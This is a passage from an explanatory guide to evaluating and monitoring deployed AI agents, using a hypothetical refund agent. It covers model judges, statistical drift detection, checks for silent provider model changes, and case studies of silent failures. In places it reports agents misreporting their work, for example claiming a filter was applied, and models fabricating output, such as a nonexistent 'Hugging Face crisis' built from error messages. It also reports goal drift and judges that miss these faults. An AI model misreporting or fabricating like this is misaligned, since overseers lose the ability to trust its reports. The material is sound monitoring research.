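In the interviews, every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. In two cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Some teams also waited a long time to learn about mistakes. For insurance agents, the feedback came as financial losses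 or delays in approving patients' treatment.

Reliability was the biggest difficulty. Of 29 survey respondents, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge. Three problems recurred in the interviews:

- Test sets were incomplete, so experts had to review output while the team built better ones.
- Agents made more errors on complex tasks, especially those that combined different kinds of data.
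- Older company systems came with security and compliance requirements that limited what the agent could do.

The teams dealt with this mainly by restricting their agents. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows with predefined steps, and six allowed their agents only to read data. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human evaluation was therefore often part of the product, with an expert approving each proposal before it was carried out. The refund agent pays the customer within seconds, so no expert approves its decisions first.

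Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through their own networks and at events for agent builders, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The data are also more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since. The interviews still help explain why teams chose these methods, but the percentages may have changed.

### Building a model judge

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output by comparing a record of the session with a written standard. "Was this a good answer?" is a poor standard because two people could interpret it differently. Anthropic recommends tasks and criteria clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. For the refund agent, a judge could check whether the refunded order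 contains the item the customer complained about.

The scoring standard needs a category for every kind of failure that matters. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used generated conversations to study the judge built into a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge scored intent, brand voice and personalization. It had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that human reviewers found, such as problems with the cart, order confirmation or allergies. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about cart or confirmation problems and marked 113 of them as brand voice failures.

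None of those notes had any effect, because the automatic check that passed or failed each conversation didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded condition. This is the main reason the check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. The judge had often detected that something was wrong.

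After writing the standard, the shop needs people to label sessions. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts each labelled the same 100 agent runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Hiding the verdicts matters because people tend to agree with one they can already see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling form.

*MM-ToolSandBox* gave its experts exactly the same information as the judge, which tests whether the judge applies the standard as people would. The shop also needs to know whether the verdicts are true. If the judge and the reviewers see only the chat, they may all agree that the customer received her refund even if she didn't. The reviewers who measure the judge's errors should therefore also see the payment records.

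A random sample will contain many good sessions and very few bad ones. The shop can add bad sessions from confirmed complaints, but these over-represent the faults that customers notice. It can also create bad sessions by altering good ones. For example, it could change the order number in a correct refund. *BabelJudge* (2026) alters correct agent runs in nine ways, so that the right verdict is known in advance.

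The shop uses these labels to calculate the judge's catch rate, which is the share of bad sessions it flags, and its false-flag rate, which is the share of good sessions it flags. The shop should measure both on sessions it did not use while adjusting the judge's instructions, or the results will look too good.

### Single turns and whole sessions

A judge can read one reply at a time or the whole session. Scoring single replies is quick and shows where a problem occurred. It works for faults visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. But it would miss the wrong refund, which no single reply reveals.

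Zhang and colleagues give a more dangerous example. A customer asks what is in her cart, mentions that she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should confirm it depends on what she added earlier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges catch fewer faults when recognising them requires more of the conversation. Their data only partly support this, because the judge's notes often mentioned cart and confirmation problems, and they don't report how many of those notes were correct.

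Evidence from agents that operate phones is clearer. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared a judge given only the last screenshot with one given 48 screenshots from across the run. The additional screenshots raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. But with the total number of pixels held constant, 192 small screenshots gave worse results than 48 larger ones.

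A judge can also read the whole run and score each step. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives the judge a complete run in one request and asks which subgoal each step serves and whether the step makes progress. The judge can assess each step in context, and the step scores show where the run went wrong.

The shop can't use a judge's error rate on turns as its error rate on sessions. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each good turn, independently of the others, and the shop counts a session as bad if any turn is flagged. The shop will then wrongly flag about 9.6% of good ten-turn sessions. A session-level judge has to wait until the conversation ends, so the shop may want turn-level checks for faults that need an immediate response.

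### How reliable judges are on agent runs

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges of agent runs. None exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. The judges often accepted the agent's own account of its work. In one case, an agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had not, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges were even worse at detecting harmful side effects. When a judge reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

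By November 2026, newer models showed a different pattern. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested them on 292 runs from the same benchmark. Their precision was 77% to 89%, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. In detecting side effects, their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of real cases found, were 27% to 34%. These are higher than the 11% to 13% that Lù and colleagues reported for one judge in 2025, but still too low to rely on.

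Judges have done much better when they had detailed criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.90. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that checked written subgoals in customer-service and tool-use tasks, but the sample was small and the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Some of the improvement over the 2025 results probably comes from stronger models, but answering a narrow question is also easier than judging whether a whole run succeeded.

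Wang, Gu and colleagues tested judges for phone agents, and the best was 90.9% accurate on 931 runs. Their human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so some of the judge's errors may be on runs where people would also disagree.

Two findings are especially relevant to the refund agent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites work by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in runs whose final answer was correct. *BabelJudge* lists overlooking wrong tool arguments as a known weakness of judges, and the agent's wrong order number is such an argument.

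### When bad sessions are rare

About half the phone runs failed. Failures are much rarer in most live services, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose the shop has 100,000 sessions and 0.5% of them are bad. Its judge catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Good sessions | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
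| All sessions | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 flagged sessions, or 8.3%, are bad. The judge is about 95% accurate overall, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. The flags are still useful for finding failures: a reviewer who reads 200 flagged sessions will find about 17 bad ones, compared with about one in 200 random sessions. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% would raise the share of flags that are correct to 31%.

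The flag rate of 5.4% is also nearly eleven times the true rate of bad sessions. If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for this. Let *t* be the true share of bad sessions, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate. Flags come from bad sessions that the judge catches and good sessions that it wrongly flags, so the flag rate *r* is

*r* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*t*

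Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, this is (5.425% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 0.425% / 0.85 = 0.5%, which is the correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-flag rate. If the shop believes the rate is 4.5% instead of 5%, its estimate is 0.925% / 0.855, or about 1.1%, more than double the true figure. If it believes the rate is 5.5%, the estimate falls below zero. An error in the catch rate matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.5% to about 0.57%.

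Negative estimates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected values were below zero.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random sessions, and the shop uses those labels to correct the judge's result for all 100,000. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5% rate being estimated. If the shop ignores the judge and counts the bad sessions among the 1,000, the standard error is about 0.2 points.

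The judge helps more when failures are common. If 20% of sessions were bad, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the reviewers' count alone. For rare failures like the wrong refund, the shop should estimate the rate from a random human sample and use the judge to find examples.

### Rechecking the judge

A judge's measured error rates may not stay valid if the model behind it changes. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the same judging method could vary by 5.6 to 10.5 points depending on the model used. Of the two models whose errors they examined closely, one was too strict and the other too lenient. If the provider updates the judge's model, the flag rate can change even though the refund agent has not. The shop can detect a change in the judge by having it rescore a fixed set of labelled sessions.

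That test reuses old sessions, so it can't show whether the judge's errors change with a new version of the agent, whose mistakes may be harder to recognise. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined 20 pairs of coding agents, each an earlier and a later configuration, on tasks with automated tests. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges also tended to accept more failed solutions from more capable agents.

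Old error rates can badly distort the estimate because the correction formula divides any mistake in the false-flag rate by *c* − *f*, which is small for a weak judge. If *c* − *f* is 0.4, an unnoticed two-point rise in the false-flag rate adds nearly five points to the estimated rate of bad sessions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which using the same error rates for two models made the better one look worse, with an interval that excluded the correct answer.

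After changing the agent's model, prompt or tools, the shop should therefore have reviewers label sessions from the new version. Li recommends comparing two versions by labelling their output on the same tasks. Adding the judge's scores to 80 tasks labelled this way narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5%.

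## Noticing that quality has declined over time

Once the shop has scored sessions for several weeks, it can check whether the service is getting worse. This is one form of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or quality. Suppose the refund agent handled 90% of sessions correctly in March and 87% in May. At 1,000 sessions a day, that is 30 more failures daily, but no single day looks alarming. The shop has to work out whether the fall is real and what caused it.

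### What changes while a service runs

The provider may replace the model or change how it runs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites a changelog showing that the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The paper also mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

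Changes to prompts and tools can also lower quality. The chatbot Grok had three incidents on the social network X in 2025 after rogue employees or a bad update modified its system prompt. If an agent's order tool starts returning a customer's last 20 orders instead of the last five, the agent has more chances to pick the wrong one.

Sometimes the success rate falls only because users start sending harder requests. Suppose the agent handles 95% of simple requests correctly and 75% of complicated ones. If complicated requests grow from 20% to 35% of the total, the overall success rate falls from 91% to 88%, and undoing the latest prompt edit would not help.

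An agent's memory also grows with use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 sessions, with questions about earlier facts at ten checkpoints. A memory that kept only summaries lost 88% of the facts by the end with GPT-4o mini, and 56% with the newer gpt-6-luna. In a simple store that kept everything, similar entries crowded out the right one, and accuracy fell by 37 percentage points with either model. Stores that kept every version of a fact often returned an old one.

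Two causes of decline can also combine. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory, one system that rewrites its own notes lost a further 64% of its stored facts, while retrieval stores barely changed. Most wrong answers still looked complete, so a deployer needs test questions about facts the agent should remember. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) tested the similarity of stored entries as a simpler warning sign on 805 memory snapshots, but it did not predict collapse.

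### Decline within one long session

An agent can also get worse between the first and fiftieth turn of one conversation, while its model, prompt and tools stay the same. The shop should measure this separately from drift over weeks. Otherwise, if customers start having longer conversations, the average score may fall even though the agent is as good as before at any given turn.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) found that 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% on the same tasks when a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so it has more to do with incomplete instructions than with length. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a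 similar drop in question answering, with and without document retrieval.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested length more directly, with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns. A model judge checked whether each reply still followed the user's instructions on matters such as style and format. With one instruction given at the start, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added instructions during the conversation, up to three in total, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the first case and up to 40% in the second.

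Accuracy returned to its initial level whenever the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, then fell faster than it had the first time. The age of an instruction therefore seems to matter as well as the length of the conversation. Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, and several were small, so the strongest current models may do better. For coding agents, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that each additional function written in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following an instruction, though the decline was uneven.

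The most useful evidence on current agents comes from *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, November 2026), which compared agents' results on the same tasks in fresh sessions and in sessions of up to 40 tasks, where the conversation and files carried over. GPT-5.4's average result stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its fresh-session result and Claude Opus 4.6's within 1.7, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by 5.9. Consistency fell more than the averages suggest. GPT-5.4's average on coding tasks changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

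All three models produced 20% to 60% less output per task, and on the assistant tasks the drop began with the second task. Part of the reduction came from reusing earlier work, including its mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and later tasks relied on it. Runs that used scripts with such a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had retrieved everything. This comparison is observational, so the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

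Performance was worse with a larger context window. With a million-token window, success on coding tasks fell 4.3 points below the fresh-session result for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. A very small window also lowered accuracy on the assistant tasks, because the harness had to summarise the history often. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) likewise found that shortening the history steepened the decline in nine older models. That evidence is weaker because the paper's projected success rates don't match its own formula.

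Some sessions pass from one model to another, for example when a harness switches to a cheaper model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents in a simulated trading task usually kept to their goal under pressure. But they often drifted from it when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

A deployer can't measure decline within sessions just by plotting scores against turn number, because conversations that reach turn 50 often involve harder problems. Froger and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same tasks in both settings. The shop could similarly add a test request with a known answer to copies of short and long sessions.

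### A baseline and a fixed set of tasks

To detect a decline over weeks, the shop needs to compare later periods with a baseline period of normal operation. The baseline should cover whole weeks, because weekend customers may have different requests. It should also stay fixed, because if quality falls by half a point a week, comparing each week with the previous one shows only a half-point drop, even after 12 weeks, when the total decline is six points.

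A fixed baseline can become outdated, especially for agents that learn or face changing inputs, according to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026). A team will need a new baseline after a major release, but it should also keep the old one, or it could miss a gradual decline over several releases.

The most widespread way to monitor drift is to score live output, often with a model judge, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). But live scores also change when the users change. The shop can remove that effect by running a fixed set of tasks every day. For example, it could write 100 refund requests with known correct outcomes and run them on a copy of the order database, with a payment tool that sends no money. Because output varies, each task should run several times, starting from the same database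 state each time so that earlier refunds don't affect the results.

The fixed tasks will miss problems that they don't cover, so the shop still needs live scores. Using both helps to narrow down the cause of a decline:

| Cause | Effect on the fixed tasks | Live sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Provider changes the model | Scores may fall | All, or a random share |
| Prompt edit | Scores fall if a task covers the edited rule | Those using the new prompt |
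| Altered tool | Scores fall if the tasks use the same version of the tool | Those that call the tool |
| New mix of users | None | The mix changes, but success on each type of request doesn't |
| Growing memory | None if each task starts with an empty memory | Those of customers with long histories |
| Longer sessions | None if each task starts a new session | Late turns |

### How many sessions a comparison needs

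Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that deployers should compare one period with another using formal tests with known error rates. Monitoring in medicine is often manual and sporadic, and they cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

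They first test whether the data have changed, either in the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the correct answers. They then test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. The distinction matters because a change in the data may do no harm. If the refund agent gets more questions about coffee machines and answers them equally well, nothing needs repair.

Dolin and colleagues explicitly exclude language models, but their performance test still suits the refund agent once the shop has scored its sessions, provided the sessions in each period are independent. Tests on the inputs are harder to apply to the agent because free text can vary in many more ways than a table of measurements, so these tests need more data.

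The number of sessions needed depends on two choices. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. If the success rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of sessions needed in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

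The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The shop therefore needs about 1,770 scored sessions from before the change and the same number from after it, assuming the scores are correct. With the error rates of the model judge in the earlier example, it would need about 3,040.

A severe fault in a small part of the traffic is much harder to detect in the average. Suppose a fault cuts success from 90% to 50%, but only in 2% of sessions. The overall rate then falls by just 0.8 points, to 89.2%:

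7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0963) / 0.008² ≈ 22,800

If the shop compares only the affected sessions, it needs far fewer:

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.25) / 0.4² ≈ 17

Affected sessions make up 2% of traffic, so the shop needs about 850 sessions in total to collect 17 affected ones. The formula is less accurate for such small samples, and a common variant gives 20 instead of 17, which raises the total to about 1,000. At 1,000 sessions a day, the shop could detect the fault after one day instead of 23.

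This is why the shop should split its scores by application version, session age, type of request and length of customer history. The groups don't have to match the fault exactly. If a group contains all the affected sessions and an equal number of unaffected ones, its score falls from 90% to 70%. The shop then needs 59 sessions from the group, or about 1,475 overall.

Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. With 50 groups, the shop can keep the overall risk at about 5% by testing each at the 0.1% level. It then needs 37 sessions from the affected group, or 1,850 overall, which is still far below 22,800. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found the same advantage after adding a decline in one topic to real data. Separate tests by topic detected the mild version of the decline, but a test on the pooled scores never did.

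### Checking every day

These calculations are for a single comparison, but a monitoring system usually makes one every day. If nothing has changed, 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team that gets a false alarm most months will probably start to ignore its alarms.

A control chart reduces false alarms by flagging only unusually large deviations. Suppose the shop scores 500 sessions a day and the baseline failure rate is 10%. The standard error of the daily rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline, which is 14%. If nothing changes, the daily rate will exceed that limit less than once a year on average. Daily rates often vary more than this formula assumes, so the shop should check the limit against the actual spread on baseline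 days.

Control charts are good at detecting sudden, large changes but slow to detect small ones. If the failure rate rises to only 12%, the chance of exceeding the limit on any one day is about 8%, so the alarm takes about 13 days on average.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the daily deviations. Each day, the shop takes the failure rate, subtracts the baseline and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. This example uses an allowance of one point and a threshold of five:

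| Day | Failure rate | Rate minus 11% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.2% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.6% | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 11.4% | +0.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 13.0% | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10.8% | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 12.8% | +1.8 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No day in the table reaches the control chart's 14% limit. With these settings, CUSUM detects a rise to 12% after about six days on average. A common choice for the allowance is half the change the shop wants to detect. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection.

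Sequential tests allow the shop to check after every session and still limit the total risk of a false alarm. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the agent has got worse. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 10%. Each failed session doubles the gambler's money, and each successful one takes away a ninth of it. If the rate is still 10%, the bet is fair, because

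0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The shop can therefore raise an alarm when the money reaches $20, with a false-alarm risk of no more than 5% however often it checks. If the failure rate doubles to 20%, the money reaches $20 after roughly 70 sessions.

If the failure rate rises only to 13%, the gambler in this example will tend to lose money, and the test will probably miss the change. With a smaller bet, the test would detect it after about 650 sessions, assuming the shop knows its baseline rate exactly. Since nobody knows in advance how large a change will be, practical methods adjust the bet using the sessions seen so far.

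Li compared such a betting test with common alternatives for detecting changes in a model judge from its scores on a fixed labelled set. An ordinary test, repeated at the 5% level after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. The betting test detected a real change in the judge's model in all 60 runs. A carefully tuned method related to CUSUM kept false alarms low but detected the change only 8% of the time.

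### Checking whether the provider's model has changed

If scores on a fixed set of tasks fall, the cause could be the provider's model or the team's own prompt, tools or harness. To check the model separately, the team can send it the same short requests at regular intervals without going through the harness. The team should also check that the model name in each response is the one it expects, although the provider can change the model or its servers without changing the name.

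Early work compared test scores or samples of text. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this takes thousands of queries and that the versions were already known to be different. It also describes DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

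Gao and colleagues (2024) collected replies to the same prompts from two services and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. This allows for the normal variation between replies. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

One method for detecting that a model has changed would cost $0.14 a year. It sends the model the letter "x" and requests a single token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests, so the method averages them over a batch of requests and measures the difference between an old batch and a new one. It then repeatedly shuffles the requests between the two batches. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably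 changed.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about the changes, but none confirmed any. The method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned.

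The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At temperature zero, where a model should always choose the likeliest token, tiny numerical variations can make it alternate between the two. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. The procedure has three steps:

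1. Send many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that give more than one answer.
2. Send each of these 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
3. Send each three more times at every later check, and look for a lasting change in the mix.

In a 23-day trial with daily checks of 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes in eight. One was Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model, which was listed in the company's changelog. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a separate trial on 131 endpoints, the search for suitable prompts succeeded on 78%. The method fails if the provider hides the start of the model's output.

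A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that uses 200 ordinary requests. The test runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings, such as temperature, tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, so the test first corrects for a general shift. It then counts the replies that are still very surprising.

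When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. With default settings, however, *API-TAIL* completely missed one substitute at that rate, an older release of the same model. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

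A deployer that buys access to a closed model through a reseller can check whether the reseller has substituted another model by comparing its service with the official one. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. If the official service itself has changed, the deployer would instead need to compare against answers saved from before the change.

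A detected change isn't necessarily harmful. New hardware can alter the probabilities slightly without affecting customers, and a new model may be better than the old one. The shop can use one of the cheap checks every hour and run its refund tasks whenever it detects a change. It should also keep running those tasks every day, because a few probes can miss a fault that affects only some requests.

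## Finding failures that trigger no alarm

Scores and drift charts cover only what somebody decided to measure. A failure is silent when its error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, as can happen with a wrong refund.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, or about one in six. The traces came from two security-focused datasets, where output could pass its unit tests and still break a security requirement, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a refund service fails silently. Figures for deployed systems are harder to get. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that issue trackers and incident reports under-represent silent failures because nothing prompts anyone to file a report.

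Standard metrics can also stay steady during a serious fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites Pandey's study of seven failure modes in agent systems, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single system closely. Wu runs a personal assistant that sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord, keeps more than 1,100 notes and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest. It runs on one Mac, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks of its rules and settings. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed in production while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

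| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A monitoring script crashed on text that the Mac's tools could not read, and stayed dead for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of them the right one, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
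| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour silence began when the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the harness reserved for a special feature. Whenever that file had content, the harness instructed the model to answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. The messaging software removed that code before sending, so the user got no reply to any message.

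In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled programs access to the drive. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log. The search took so long partly because macOS had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu counted only silent failures, which excludes any that a test caught at once. The same selection partly explains why the existing checks would have fully caught none of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed in advance. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind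 of fault that no check had ever covered.

The study covers one system with one operator over eight weeks, and Wu notes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without an independent annotator. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The study does not include failures that were still undetected when it ended. The incidents are good evidence that these mechanisms exist, but not of how common they are in other systems.

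### How error messages became a news analysis

The assistant has a nightly job that looks for connections across about 290 notes. A model first reads the notes in batches, and a second model call combines the findings. One night, it went wrong as follows:

1. Text that the assistant had collected from the web contained a malformed character. This interrupted the program that was writing a request to the model, so the request arrived incomplete.
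2. The software in front of the model rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job printed its error messages to the same output channel that the next program read as data. The store of findings filled up with error messages.
4. The second model call received these messages, with an instruction to find signals across different fields. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
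5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu divides the causes of an incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts it, in this case the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the failure, which was the shared channel for errors and data. The concealer is the missing safeguard that would have exposed the failure. Here, no check examined the stored findings or compared the digest with its sources.

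Wu made several repairs, the most important of which was to send error messages to a separate channel. This took one redirection operator in the script. Removing the malformed character would have fixed only the trigger, and text from the web will always contain other malformed characters.

Similarly, if the refund agent's order tool returned an error page as ordinary text, the agent might tell a customer that the courier was having technical problems. Every span would show success, and the reply would sound reasonable. The harness can prevent this by rejecting any result from the order tool that isn't a list of orders.

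Ordinary code can fabricate output too. In another of Wu's incidents, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a simple fallback script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded the call as successful. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### An attempt to automate the reader

Since a human reader had found most of the failures, Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built a program to do part of that reading. This observer checks the assistant's output once a day for signs of fabrication. It starts with five fixed rules, which look for:

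- error codes in text meant for the user;
- confident wording about weak sources;
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications;
- claims that two unrelated things are essentially the same, without a label for the strength of the evidence;
- repeated filler or sections with no content.

If a rule fires, a model judge reads the output and must quote the evidence for its verdict. The observer searches the output for each quotation and discards any that it can't find. If none are left, the observer clears the output.

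By then Wu had labelled 24 incidents, and 16 left no text for the observer to read. A job that never runs, for example, produces no digest to check. Of the other eight incidents, three were fully visible to the observer and five were partly visible.

Wu tested the fixed rules without the judge. They caught all six known fabrications and raised no false alarms on four legitimate outputs. Wu had written the rules from those six incidents, so catching them mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. The rules caught none of four new fabrications, which included an invented conference acceptance and an error described in ordinary words instead of a code. By default, the judge runs only after a rule has fired, so it would have missed the new cases too.

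Wu wrote down the criteria for putting the observer into live use before reading the data from a trial period. On its first production run, the observer raised a false alarm about star ratings that were supposed to repeat. Wu fixed that rule, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. The live window then covered 12 observed days, also with no verdicts. Because there were no alarms, Wu reports the share of correct alarms as undefined and does not claim success. By October 5, another 56 live records had produced no verdicts.

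Output can be wrong even when there are no verdicts. On August 18, Wu noticed that a nightly digest had invented a reliability label for one source and rated another too highly. None of the five rules could detect this, so Wu added a sixth. In September, a count that should have been positive came out as zero, and Wu found that two jobs had discarded the content of 327 notes over about five months. The observer does not read those notes.

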